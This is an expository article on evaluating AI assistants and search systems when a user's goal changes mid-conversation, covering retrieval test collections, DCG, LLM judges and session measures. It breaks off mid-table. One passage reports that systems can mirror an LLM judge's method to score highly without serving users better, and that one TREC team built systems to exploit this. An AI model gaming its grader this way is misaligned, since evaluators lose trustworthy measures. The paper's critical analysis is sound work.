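# Evaluating AI assistants when the user's goal changes during the conversation

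## What changes when a user's goal shifts

The simplest way to test an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is to give it one complete request and grade its reply. In many real conversations, though, the request changes along the way. Someone planning a holiday may begin with a city and a month, remember a constraint two messages later, move the dates after seeing the fares, and turn to hotels before buying a ticket. An evaluator must first decide which version of the request to grade against, and that choice can change which of two assistants is rated better.

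Researchers in information retrieval, the field that builds and tests library catalogues and search engines, first encountered this difficulty decades before AI assistants existed. They also developed most of the concepts for handling it.

### The request and the need behind it

A request is the words a person gives to a librarian or a search engine, and the information need behind it is whatever the person lacks and hopes to find. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 2015; first published in 1968) describes four levels of need, called visceral, conscious, formalized and compromised. The first is a lack that the person feels but has not put into words, and the last is the question they put to the library, trimmed to what they think its files can answer. A good reference librarian works backwards from the compromised question by finding out why the person is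 asking and what sort of answer they expect.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) took the argument further in *ASK for Information Retrieval*. ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person notices that what they know is not enough to solve a problem but in general cannot say precisely what is missing. Search systems of the time returned the documents whose descriptions most resembled the request, which Belkin and colleagues called the best-match principle. That only makes sense if the user can describe the document that would help, and a person who could do so would often have little need to search. Of the 35 people in their design study, only two had needs for which best-match search looked intuitively appropriate. The argument does not depend on that proportion, which should carry little weight because the sample is small and the judgement came from people designing a rival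 system.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI assistants. It describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft, and asks for a "unique tone". The assistant asks what kind, but the user does not know. The user works this out only after reading one draft that feels too intimate and another that feels too distant. They want an essay that reveals a good deal but is emotionally restrained. A clarifying question could not have drawn out this preference, because the user had not yet formed it when the assistant asked.

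If people learn what they want by looking at results, their need can change during the search. Bates (1989), in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, built her model of searching around this idea. She distinguished trying new search terms to get a better match for the same question, which systems had long supported, from an evolving search, in which something the searcher reads changes the question itself. She paired evolving search with "berrypicking", in which the searcher gathers useful items a few at a time along the way and no single list of results at the end satisfies the need. The standard experiments of her day assumed one need from start to finish, so they treated it as "unfair" for a participant to change the question after seeing some documents.

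Bates drew her evidence mostly from studies of academics using printed sources, but later work suggests that online searchers shift their goals too. *Models of the Information Seeking Process* (Hearst, 2009) cites O'Day and Jeffries's interviews with 15 business analysts. The results for one goal tended to prompt new goals, and the context of the earlier searches carried over. *User redefinition of search goals through interaction with an information retrieval system* (Hider, 2004) found that results in a library catalogue quite frequently led users to revise their goals. Hider then coded the logs of an online search service for conceptual differences between successive queries, and found more redefinition on databases that displayed abstracts. The logs record queries rather than goals, so some of the changes he counted may have been better wordings of the same question. But rewording alone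 doesn't easily explain why new concepts were more common on databases with abstracts.

### Four kinds of user move

"The user changed the request" can describe several different events. For example, a traveller asks an assistant for a cheap flight to Lisbon in May. In the second message, the traveller adds that a toddler is coming. In the third, the traveller moves the trip to June. In the fourth, the traveller writes, "What about Porto? No, keep Lisbon." In the fifth, the traveller asks for somewhere to stay.

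The traveller's mention of the toddler is a disclosure. The child was always coming, so the assistant learns something new but the goal does not change. The move to June is a revision, because a new value replaces the old one for one requirement. Porto is a rejected proposal, which leaves the goal as it was before the message. The request for lodging is a task switch. Only the revision and the task switch are goal shifts in the strict sense.

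After a disclosure, the assistant should add a requirement and keep the rest, while after a revision it should also drop an old one. A task switch is harder because the assistant has to work out which requirements carry over. Lisbon, June and the toddler plainly apply to the lodging as well, but the assistant has to guess whether "cheap" does.

Rejected proposals have caused trouble for automatic booking systems. Most of these systems kept a single record of what the user wanted and overwrote it whenever the user named a new value, so recording Porto erased Lisbon. In *Frames*, El Asri, Schulz and colleagues (2017) set out to collect conversations in which this matters. They recorded 1,369 text chats in which one person looked for a holiday package and another, with access to a database of packages, played the booking system. They chose travel because people asking about a bus usually know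 which one they want, whereas people booking a flight compare options, backtrack and settle many details as they search.

Schulz, Zumer and colleagues (2017), in *A Frame Tracking Model for Memory-Enhanced Dialogue Systems*, counted what the users in those chats did. In 3,785 of 10,407 user messages, or 36%, the user changed which set of requirements was under discussion. A system with a single record could have followed 1,684 of these changes, in which the user only replaced a value given earlier. In 787, the user went back to something from before the preceding message. The 36% overestimates how often goals shift, because it includes messages in which the user only accepted an offer. There were also only 12 participants, and they were working through assigned tasks, some of which required them to compare cities. Still, the counts show that users return to earlier options often enough, in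 this sort of task, that an assistant needs to remember those options.

One user in the corpus asks "how about to Tijuana then?", which has the same form as the traveller's question about Porto. When such a question is asked, nobody can tell whether the user is changing the goal or raising an option they are about to reject. This problem doesn't arise in the traveller's example because the question and its withdrawal are in the same message. If the traveller had stopped after "What about Porto?", a sensible assistant would have looked up fares to Porto and kept Lisbon in mind.

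### A notation for the goal

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, give these ideas a formal shape, as groundwork for experiments in which models mostly did worse once the goal began to move. They write the user's goal at turn $t$, a turn being one user message and the reply to it, as

$$I_t = (f_t,\; C_t,\; C_t^{\text{rev}},\; y_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the task, such as finding a flight, and $C_t$ is the set of requirements on it. The set $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ is the subset of $C_t$ that the user has revealed so far. The last term, $y_t$, is what counts as a correct answer, such as a number for a mathematics problem or a suite of tests for a piece of software. Three of the four moves then have simple definitions.

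- **Disclosure:** $f_t$ and $C_t$ stay the same and $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ grows.
- **Revision:** $f_t$ stays the same, and so does the number of revealed requirements, but at least one requirement takes a new value.
- **Task switch:** $f_t$ changes, and requirements that both tasks share keep their values.

The traveller's conversation looks like this in the notation:

| Turn | Move | Task | Requirements revealed so far |
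|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening request | Find a flight | Lisbon, May, cheap |
| 2 | Disclosure | Find a flight | Lisbon, May, cheap, toddler |
| 3 | Revision | Find a flight | Lisbon, June, cheap, toddler |
| 4 | Rejected proposal | Find a flight | Lisbon, June, cheap, toddler |
| 5 | Task switch | Find lodging | Lisbon, June, toddler |

Tack and colleagues do not include rejected proposals. A rejected proposal could be written as $I_t = I_{t-1}$, a turn in which the user speaks but the goal stays the same. Their program composes each user message from the difference between one state and the next, so it could not generate a message for such a turn.

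A second gap concerns requirements that the user adds during the conversation. Suppose the traveller had not decided to bring the child until turn 2. This is not a disclosure, because $C_t$ has gained a member, nor a revision, because the number of revealed requirements has gone up. Kim and colleagues model this case. In their model, the user's requirements only accumulate, $I_0 \subseteq I_1 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_T$, as the assistant's replies bring new ones to mind. But they assume that users never abandon a requirement once they have discovered it, which excludes the move to June.

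An evaluator reading the transcript often cannot tell whether the user had a newly stated requirement in mind from the start or had only just decided on it. This hardly matters for grading later replies, since the assistant must meet the requirement either way, but it does matter for grading earlier ones. If the traveller had always planned to bring the toddler, the assistant could have found out by asking at turn 1 who was travelling, but the question might have revealed nothing if the traveller had not yet decided.

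### Which goal to grade against

Suppose two assistants handle the traveller's conversation. Assistant A follows the goal in force, meaning what the user wants at a given turn after every addition, change and rejection so far. Assistant B keeps answering the first request, so it offers cheap flights to Lisbon in May for one adult five times. An evaluator gives each reply a grade from 0 to 3, called its gain. A reply that fully fits the chosen goal earns 3 and loses a point for each requirement it gets wrong, while a reply to a different task earns 0. The evaluator counts only requirements that the user has already revealed, so neither assistant loses a point at turn 1 for not knowing about the toddler.

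| Turn | A, goal in force | A, first request | B, goal in force | B, first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 7 | 15 |

The replies are the same in both halves of the comparison, so the winner depends only on the standard used to grade them. An evaluator who writes down one request at the start and grades everything against it will prefer B, though nobody would do so knowingly. Bates objected to this first-goal standard. It appeals for practical reasons, since every system faces an identical request and the evaluator needs only one set of grades.

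Grading against the user's current goal takes more work, because someone has to label the goal at every turn. Henderson, Thomson and Williams (2016) did this in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, for a contest among programs that track what callers to a telephone restaurant guide want. Callers changed at least one requirement in about 40% of the calls, nearly always the type of food. The organisers had encouraged this by asking some callers to find more than one restaurant, or a kind of restaurant that did not exist. In the main scoring scheme, the correct label at each turn was the value the caller had most recently stated. One simple baseline program kept whichever value it had heard with the most confidence so far in the call. Like a milder form of assistant B, it would keep looking for Chinese food after the caller had switched to Italian, unless the speech recogniser was more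 confident about "Italian" than it had been about "Chinese".

Henderson and colleagues also had a second scheme, which labelled earlier turns with the value the caller later settled on, to test whether a program could predict what callers wanted before they said it. Under that scheme, both assistants would lose a point at turn 1 for not anticipating the toddler.

The remaining choice is the final goal, the one the user has when the conversation ends. Search researchers used it for a time because they could not agree on anything better. *Whole-Session Evaluation of Interactive Information Retrieval Systems* (Belkin, Dumais and colleagues, 2012) reports on a meeting about how to evaluate a session, the run of queries one person makes in one sitting. Two participants described how the Session Track, a shared test at the annual Text REtrieval Conference, scored systems only on the last query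 of each session. One of them, Ben Carterette, had helped to organise the track and called this a compromise. Another participant, Paul Bennett, gave an example of what it misses. Someone in Pennsylvania looking for a good college nearby might start with a list of colleges in the northeast and then look up Williams, Princeton and several others in turn, learning something from nearly every query. The last query would then cover only the last college on the list. Bennett allowed that the final query is a fair guide when the searcher has only been narrowing down one question.

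Grading only the last reply against the final goal ranks the traveller's assistants correctly, with 3 for A and 0 for B. But it would also give full marks to an assistant that bungled every flight search and then handled the lodging well. Grading all five replies against the final goal isn't a good fix, because A would earn nothing for four flight searches that the traveller asked for and presumably still wants. For most purposes the goal in force is the right standard, and the main reason to use either of the others is cost. It isn't perfectly neutral, though, because the assistant's replies can influence what the user wants next.

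None of the three standards measures whether the user was satisfied, so an evaluator has to collect that separately, usually by asking. At the end of each chat, El Asri and colleagues had the user rate the cooperativeness of the person playing the booking system from 1 to 5. Separately, the person playing the system was shown the user's assigned task and judged whether the user had accomplished it. More than 70% of the chats received the top rating, even though the researchers had told the people playing the system to behave badly now and then, and had deliberately set some tasks that no package in the database could meet. A traveller can think well of an assistant that found nothing, and can also be dissatisfied because every fare in June is more than they can pay, even if the assistant did everything right.

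## Test collections built around one fixed request

Grading every result against one unchanging request goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at Cranfield in England. Librarians in the 1950s argued over which way of indexing a collection worked best, and Cleverdon wanted measurements. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes Cleverdon's two main experiments. In the first, his team indexed 18,000 papers under four schemes and searched them with 1,200 questions. Each question had one target paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper.

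The second experiment, in the early 1960s, used only 1,400 documents but judged them far more thoroughly. Cleverdon took about 200 recent research papers and asked their authors to write down the question each paper addressed and to rate each work it cited by relevance to that question. His students then checked every document against every question and asked the authors about anything promising they had missed. This produced a test collection in the modern sense, with a fixed set of documents, a set of written requests (221 here) and relevance judgments, which are grades for how well a document answers a request.

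To test a search system, a researcher loads the documents, submits the requests one at a time and saves the ranked list returned for each. A program looks up the grade of every listed document and computes a score for each list from those grades. The system's overall score is the average across requests. Once the grades exist, anyone can test a new system without recruiting users.

### Scoring a ranked list

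The formula that recurs most often in this field is discounted cumulated gain (DCG), which comes from a family of measures by Kalervo Järvelin and colleagues. It adds up the grades in the list and gives less credit to documents further down, because searchers are less likely to reach them. For the first $k$ results, with $g_i$ as the grade of the document at rank $i$,

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

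Some researchers replace $g_i$ with $2^{g_i}-1$, which gives more weight to the highest grades. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example types "where to stay in Lisbon" into a search engine, and an assessor grades four results from 0 to 3.

| Rank | Page | Grade | Divided by | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guide to hostels | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Airport information | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
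| 3 | Hotels and apartments by neighbourhood | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | City guide with a paragraph on lodging | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |

The DCG is 3.93. Some requests have more good documents than others, so evaluators divide the DCG by that of the best possible ordering to get normalized DCG, or nDCG. If these are the only relevant pages, the best order has grades 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a DCG of 4.76. The nDCG is therefore 3.93 / 4.76, or 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

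### Pooling the documents to judge

Cleverdon's students could check 1,400 short records against every question, but nobody can do this for millions of documents. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed judging only a pool of documents that several independent searches had found. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992, applied this idea on a large scale. Research groups ran the same 50 requests on the same documents and sent in their ranked lists. The organisers merged the top 100 documents from each list, and an assessor, usually the person who had written the request, judged the whole pool. Documents outside the pool counted as irrelevant. According to Sanderson, even with pooling an assessor had to read an average of 1,464 documents per request, and a year's judging took about 75 person-days.

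Pooling misses some relevant documents. When Donna Harman, who led TREC, had assessors look at ranks 101 to 200, they found 11% more relevant documents in one year's collection and 21% more in the next. These omissions only distort a comparison if they hurt some systems more than others. Justin Zobel tested this by deleting the relevant documents that only one system had contributed and rescoring that system as though it had never taken part. The rankings hardly changed. When Büttcher and colleagues later deleted the documents that only searches with human help had found, those searches moved somewhat more in the rankings. An old collection may therefore undervalue a new system that finds relevant documents earlier systems couldn't.

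### When assessors disagree

Relevance judgments also depend on who makes them. In 1968 Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton compared the judgments of people who had written 48 requests with those of subject experts. The two groups often disagreed, but three versions of a search system ranked in the same order under both sets of judgments. Three versions is a small sample, but Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found very high correlations between rankings based on different people's judgments across the many systems submitted to TREC.

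She measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{n_C - n_D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems, $n_C$ is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, and $n_D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. With ten systems, swapping two adjacent systems in one of two identical rankings lowers $\tau$ to 0.96. Voorhees suggested treating rankings with a $\tau$ of at least 0.9 as equivalent.

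TREC's early requests came with a paragraph explaining what the searcher wanted. Many newer collections offer only a few words from a search log. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested whether system rankings still stay similar with these short queries when judges disagree. Eight researchers re-judged passages for 43 of them. Their grades matched the originals poorly, but the system rankings from the two sets of grades correlated at about 0.88 to 0.90.

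Much of the disagreement came from assessors having to guess the user's need. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined the sibling of someone with cerebral palsy wondering what to expect. Another imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and wanted only the link between them, and rejected nearly every passage. In the Lisbon list, an assessor who pictures a parent with a toddler might give the hostel guide 0 instead of 2, which would lower the nDCG of the same four results from 0.83 to 0.53.

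This stability has limits. Sanderson cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which judges without subject knowledge produced a different ranking of systems than experts did. Parry and colleagues found that several systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, often dropped in the ranking under the new judgments. They suspect that years of tuning on one popular collection have fitted these systems to how the original assessors interpreted the queries.

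The choice of goal still matters, despite the findings of these studies. Assessors' disagreements mostly average out over many requests because they don't consistently favour one system. Grading against an outdated request, however, consistently favours systems that, like assistant B, ignore the user's changes, so adding more conversations would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

The Cranfield method holds constant the need behind each request, the person judging it, and the value of a document, regardless of what else the searcher has read. Researchers objected early on to the last of these. William Goffman pointed out that a document may be useless to someone who has just read the same information elsewhere. The method lasted anyway because these simplifications make experiments easy to repeat and let rival groups compare results directly. Of 40 papers that Sanderson sampled from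 the field's main conference in 2004, 28 used TREC collections. Other researchers have checked whether higher scores correspond to more satisfied users.

### Conversations written in advance

TREC extended the method to conversation with its Conversational Assistance Track (CAsT), which ran from 2019 to 2022, and then with the Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT). *TREC iKAT 2025* (Aliannejadi, Lupart and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version. For its offline task, the organisers wrote both sides of 17 conversations. At each turn, a system receives the conversation so far, the user's next message and a list of facts about the user, such as "I want to increase my protein intake". It ranks passages from the web and writes a reply. The next turn continues from the organisers' script, whatever the system wrote.

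Each turn is a small Cranfield experiment with its own request and judgments. The main score is nDCG over the first five passages, averaged across turns with equal weights. Assessors judge passages against the current message, the conversation and facts about the user, so which passages count as relevant can change from turn to turn.

In 2025 the systems did better on later turns, peaking at turn 14, whereas systems in CAsT had done best at the start. This is weak evidence that systems have learned to follow long conversations. The conversations averaged 11 turns, so the figures for the deepest turns come from only a few conversations. On turns that depended on facts about the user, performance generally fell as the conversation went on.

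In one of the organisers' examples, a user asks where to go for a summer holiday, the assistant asks whether they enjoy hot, sunny weather, and the user replies, "No, not that much." Because the script is fixed, a system tested offline that answered the opening question with three good suggestions for cool places would still receive that reply next, along with the scripted question, which it never asked. NIST's assessors also skipped turns where the scripted reply was a clarifying question, so systems got no credit in the passage scores for asking a good one.

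### Grading by required facts

Relevance judgments work for documents because many systems can return the same document, but they don't work for a model's new reply, which nobody has graded yet. Evaluators therefore list what a good reply should contain and check each reply against the list. Such a list is one form of rubric, a short set of questions or criteria for grading.

TREC had used this approach in 2003 for questions that needed more than a one-line answer. An assessor lists "nuggets", facts that a reply either contains or lacks, and marks some as vital. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, revived it for systems that search for documents and write an answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Their main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports:

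$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully supported}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

One of the test questions is how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. A sample of nuggets for this question includes four vital ones. The printed answer says that rulers captured and sold people to Europeans and that their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale. It doesn't mention wars fought to take more captives, and it only partly covers the exchange of captives for firearms. Partial support receives no credit, so the answer scores 2 out of 4 on the vital nuggets in this sample, or 0.5.

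A nugget score is only as meaningful as the list of nuggets it is based on. For 45 turns in iKAT, NIST's assessors extracted 2,241 nuggets, about 50 per turn. The assessors' own examples of good replies covered only 25% of them, and the best system covered about the same share, so a list of everything worth knowing is a poor guide to what one user needs at one point in a conversation.

### Language models as judges

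In Pradeep and colleagues' study, NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand, and someone must then check every answer against those nuggets. Evaluators increasingly use language models for both tasks, and for the older task of judging documents.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade passages from 77 submissions to TREC. On the 27 requests that NIST's assessors also judged unaided, the system rankings based on the model's grades and the assessors' grades agreed with a $\tau$ of 0.89, using nDCG over the top 20 passages. Parry and colleagues' human assessors agreed with each other about as well on a different collection. When the systems were ranked on each request separately, however, the average $\tau$ was only 0.55. GPT-4o was more lenient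 than the assessors, giving the top grade to 384 passages that they placed one grade lower, while the two agreed on the top grade for 263.

Nugget grading shows the same gap. When Pradeep and colleagues automated the whole process, agreement with human grading was 0.73 to 0.90 for system rankings but averaged 0.36 to 0.54 within single questions. When assessors edited the nuggets and a model only checked answers against them, agreement on single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

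Newer results are also uneven. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a $\tau$ of 0.68 on one task and 0.87 on another, both about helping readers judge whether news is trustworthy. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that model and human judgments of Portuguese documents gave similar rankings under nDCG, but in one study the rankings were not similar under simpler counts of relevant documents in the top ten.

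High agreement may also be less reassuring than it looks. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) points out that, for a model, grading passages is the same task as ranking them. A system could use the judge's own method as its last step and score very well without giving users better results, and one team entered TREC with systems built to exploit this. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) adds that a system better than its judge loses marks wherever the two differ. That objection also applies to human judges, but a model is more likely to make the same mistakes as the systems it grades. In 2026 TREC added a track, AutoJudge, that ranks model judges by how well they match manual assessments, according to NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026).

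A model judge with a human-written rubric is a reasonable choice for comparing assistants' average performance over many conversations. The evidence is much weaker that it can tell whether one assistant handled one goal shift properly. A judge that consistently overlooked outdated requirements would also bias the averages.

### Rubrics for a goal that moves

An evaluator can write a separate rubric for the user's goal at each turn. After the traveller moves the trip to June, the rubric might require June fares, Lisbon as the destination and a flight suitable for a toddler. But nugget scores count only what a reply includes, so an assistant that listed fares for both May and June would get full marks. The rubric therefore also needs an item that fails a reply for still recommending May after the change, and another that fails it for recommending Porto after the traveller has rejected it. At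 two and a half hours per turn, this work would take more than 27 hours for an 11-turn conversation.

Even with better rubrics, evaluators can't credit a useful question when the transcript is fixed, because the user's next message is already written. For example, if the script first mentions a toddler in the user's second message, asking at turn 1 who is travelling doesn't change what the user says next, so the question looks like a wasted turn. Evaluators need a user who can answer, which is why iKAT added an interactive task with simulated users in 2025.

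## Measures that score a whole search session

Whether a script, a program or a person plays the user, the evaluator gets one grade per turn and has to combine the grades into a single score, using a formula called a session measure. Search researchers have proposed many session measures since 2008. The measures differ mainly in how much weight they give each turn. These weights matter a good deal when goals shift, because a shift can only come after the first turn.

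### Session DCG

Kalervo Järvelin and colleagues published session DCG (sDCG) in 2008. It extends DCG, the sum in which results further down a list count for less, to a run of queries. The evaluator works out the DCG of each result list, multiplies it by a weight that shrinks from one query to the next, and adds up the products:

$$\text{sDCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cdot \text{DCG}(q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $m$ queries and $w_i$ is its weight. Järvelin and colleagues reasoned that rewording a query takes effort, so results from a later query are worth less to the searcher.

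Researchers use two versions of the weight, which Wicaksono (2020), in *Modelling Search and Session Effectiveness*, sets side by side. The original was $1/(1+\log_4 i)$, which drops to 0.67 for the second query and 0.46 for the fifth. In 2011 Kanoulas, Carterette and colleagues, in *Evaluating Multi-Query Sessions*, switched to a gentler one:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\log_4(i+3)}$$

The first five weights are then 1, 0.861, 0.774, 0.712 and 0.667. A base larger than 4 would make the weights fall more slowly, representing a more patient searcher.

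In the earlier search for lodging in Lisbon, the four results had a DCG of 3.93. Suppose the traveller rewords the query and gets the same four pages in the best possible order, with a DCG of 4.76. The session's score is 3.93 + 0.861 × 4.76, or about 8.03. In an ideal session, every query would return the best list, for a score of 4.76 × 1.861, or about 8.86. Dividing the first score by the second gives a normalized score (nsDCG) of 0.91.

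In this example, the traveller saw the same pages twice, and the pages earned credit both times. Järvelin and colleagues allowed this because searchers in one study had overlooked useful documents at first and recognized them after a later query. Kanoulas and colleagues preferred to delete the repeats and move the remaining results up. Full credit for repeats would be hard to defend for an AI assistant, which could earn it by repeating an answer.

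The plain sum can also favor a slower assistant, because the weights shrink but never turn negative, so extra turns never lower the total. An assistant that fully answers a question in one turn, for a gain of 3, scores 3, while one that takes five turns and earns 1 each time scores 4.01. Jiang and Allan, in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, also tried dividing sDCG by the number of queries, which gives the quick assistant 3 and the slow one 0.80. They also computed the measures without discounting later queries, and saw no clear benefit from the discount.

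### Guessing when the user would have moved on

Session DCG assumes that every user reads a fixed number of results from each list and submits every query in the recorded session. In practice, some people stop reading a list after one result, and some leave after the first query. Kanoulas and colleagues showed how much these differences matter with a made-up session in which the first list contains nothing relevant and the second opens with five relevant documents. A user who reads ten results from the first list finds nothing relevant, while a user who reads one, rewords the query and reads nine from the second list finds all five relevant documents.

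Their solution was to average over all the paths a user might take. After each result, the user reads on with probability $p_{\text{down}}$ and otherwise leaves the list. After leaving a list, the user submits the next query with probability $p_{\text{reform}}$ and otherwise ends the session. The probability of leaving a list at rank $k$ is

$$P(k) = p_{\text{down}}^{\,k-1}\,(1-p_{\text{down}})$$

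and the probability that the session ends with query $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_{\text{reform}}^{\,i-1}\,(1-p_{\text{reform}})}{1-p_{\text{reform}}^{\,m}}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, since nobody can go beyond the last recorded query. For each path, the evaluator joins the results the user would have seen into one list, scores it with an ordinary measure such as nDCG, and weights that score by the path's probability.

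Kanoulas and colleagues set $p_{\text{down}}$ to 0.8, so that users stop at rank 5 on average, and $p_{\text{reform}}$ to 0.5, a value they called arbitrary. In a two-query session, only a third of the imagined users then reach the second query. To check that the measure rewarded early success, they built sessions from result lists of known quality. They then computed the average precision of what users would see, meaning the share of relevant documents among the first 20.

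| First list | Second list | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.378 |
| Good | Bad | 0.363 |
| Bad | Good | 0.271 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.254 |

The order is as intended. But replacing a good second list with a bad one lowers the score by only 0.015, compared with 0.107 for the first list. A system that failed whenever the user changed direction would lose very little of its score under these settings.

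Lipani, Carterette and Yilmaz, in *From a User Model for Query Sessions to Session Rank Biased Precision*, merged the two decisions into one. After each result, their user reads on with probability $bp$, submits a new query with probability $(1-b)p$, or leaves with probability $1-p$. If $g_{i,n}$ is the gain of the result at rank $n$ for query $i$, the session's score is

$$\text{sRBP} = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{p-bp}{1-bp}\right)^{i-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(bp)^{n-1}\,g_{i,n}$$

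where $N$ is the length of each list. They fitted this model and session DCG to 1,257 recorded sessions, using clicks to infer which results people had looked at. The squared error was 0.0046 for their model and 0.0362 for session DCG. In the fitted model, each further query counts for a little over two thirds as much as the one before.

A weight of this kind represents the chance that a user gets that far in the session. It makes sense when the evaluator treats a recorded list of queries as a template for many imagined users, some of whom would have left early. Wicaksono distinguishes this from scoring a real user's session, where the number of queries is known. If a transcript contains five user messages, the user certainly reached turn 5, so an evaluator needs some other reason to give that turn less weight.

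### Scoring the traveller's conversation

An AI assistant gives one reply per turn, so the evaluator can put each reply's gain where session DCG has the DCG of a result list. Assistant A follows the traveller's changes and assistant B keeps answering the first request. Against the goal in force, A earns 3 on every turn and B earns 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. B's session score is therefore

$$3 + 0.861 \times 2 + 0.774 \times 1 + 0.712 \times 1 + 0.667 \times 0 = 6.21$$

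| Assistant | Goal in force | First request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.04 | 6.21 |
| B | 6.21 | 12.04 |

As with the unweighted totals, the winner depends on which goal the evaluator grades against. Changing the weights in a session measure cannot correct for grades given against the wrong goal. Against the first request, B's gain is at least as high as A's on every turn, so B wins under any positive weights.

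Weights can, however, make a real difference between assistants look small. Kanoulas and colleagues imagine users who continue with probability 0.5. If we calculate the gain these users can expect over five turns, each turn is weighted by the chance of reaching it, which gives weights of 1, 0.484, 0.226, 0.097 and 0.032. Against the goal in force, A scores 5.52 and B scores 4.29. B's score is 78% of A's, compared with 52% under session DCG and 47% with equal weights. More than half of the total weight falls on the first turn, when the traveller had not yet changed anything and both assistants gave the same reply.

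### Early or late weighting

Suppose assistant C earns gains of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 over five turns, while assistant D earns 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Both assistants' gains total 10, but C's session DCG is 8.51 and D's is 7.55. Reversing the order of the turn weights would swap the scores.

Some researchers do weight late turns more heavily, on the argument that people judge a session mostly by how it ended. One such measure comes from Zhang and colleagues, and Chen, Dou and Mao (2024), in *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation*, give its formula. It multiplies each query's discounted score by a forgetting factor:

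$$e^{-\lambda(m-i)}$$

The factor is 1 for the last query and smaller for earlier ones, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the user forgets. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and the gentler discounts, the five turn weights become 0.135, 0.192, 0.285, 0.432 and 0.667, so C scores 2.65 and D scores 4.19. The formula still includes the older discount for later queries, which has the opposite effect. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.1, that discount outweighs the forgetting factor and C scores higher again.

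Wicaksono describes another recency measure, by Liu and colleagues, which updates a running score $s_i$ after each query:

$$s_i = \left(1-\frac{1}{i^{\lambda}}\right)s_{i-1} + \frac{1}{i^{\lambda}}\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the score of query $i$. The session's score is the last query's score when $\lambda$ is 0 and the average of all the query scores when $\lambda$ is 1. TREC's Session Track scored only the last query, which is the extreme case of giving later queries more weight.

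van Dijk, Ferrante and colleagues (2019), in *A Markovian Approach to Evaluate Session-based IR Systems*, left the choice open. They first work out how many documents a user will have looked at, on average, before reaching a given one. They then multiply its gain by a function of that number, which the evaluator chooses. A falling function such as $1/x$ favours early results, and a rising one such as $1+\log_{10} x$ favours late ones. A second factor, the probability that the user reaches the query at all, still shrinks as the session goes on, so a rising function doesn't guarantee that late queries count for more overall.

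The choice between early and late weighting depends on what the score is for. Early weighting suits a service whose users leave quickly if the first answer is poor. Late weighting suits predicting how people will rate the session afterwards, if the argument about endings is right. Neither is a safe default when the user's goal shifts. C may have handled Lisbon in May well and then failed to follow the move to June, and early weighting would reduce the penalty for that failure. D may have handled the flight searches badly and the lodging well, and late weighting would reduce the penalty for the flight searches.

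### The TREC Session Track

TREC ran its Session Track from 2010 to 2014. In the first year, it used pairs of queries, an opening one and a follow-up, for 150 information needs. Assessors judged 136 of the pairs. In 47 of these the second query was more specific than the first, in 42 it was more general, and in the other 47 the need itself "drifted" to a related one. When Kanoulas and colleagues tested their new measures on this collection, they left out the drifting pairs, which were the closest to a goal shift, because some of the measures require a single set of relevant documents for the whole session. They acknowledged that needs change during real searches and said they had assumed a fixed need to keep the problem tractable.

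From 2011 the organisers recorded real people searching on assigned topics. *Overview of the TREC 2014 Session Track*, by Carterette, Kanoulas and colleagues, describes the final year, when the organisers recruited searchers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This produced 1,257 sessions, compared with roughly 100 in each of the previous three years. Of these, 1,021 contained at least two queries, and competing systems had to rank pages for the last query in each. They did this first without the session's history, then with its earlier queries, result lists, clicks and timings, and finally with access to other people's sessions as well, including those on the same topic.

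Carterette, Clough and colleagues, in *Evaluating Retrieval over Sessions*, report the average nDCG over the first ten results for each year:

| Year | No history | This session's history | Other sessions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.302 | 0.308 | not tested |
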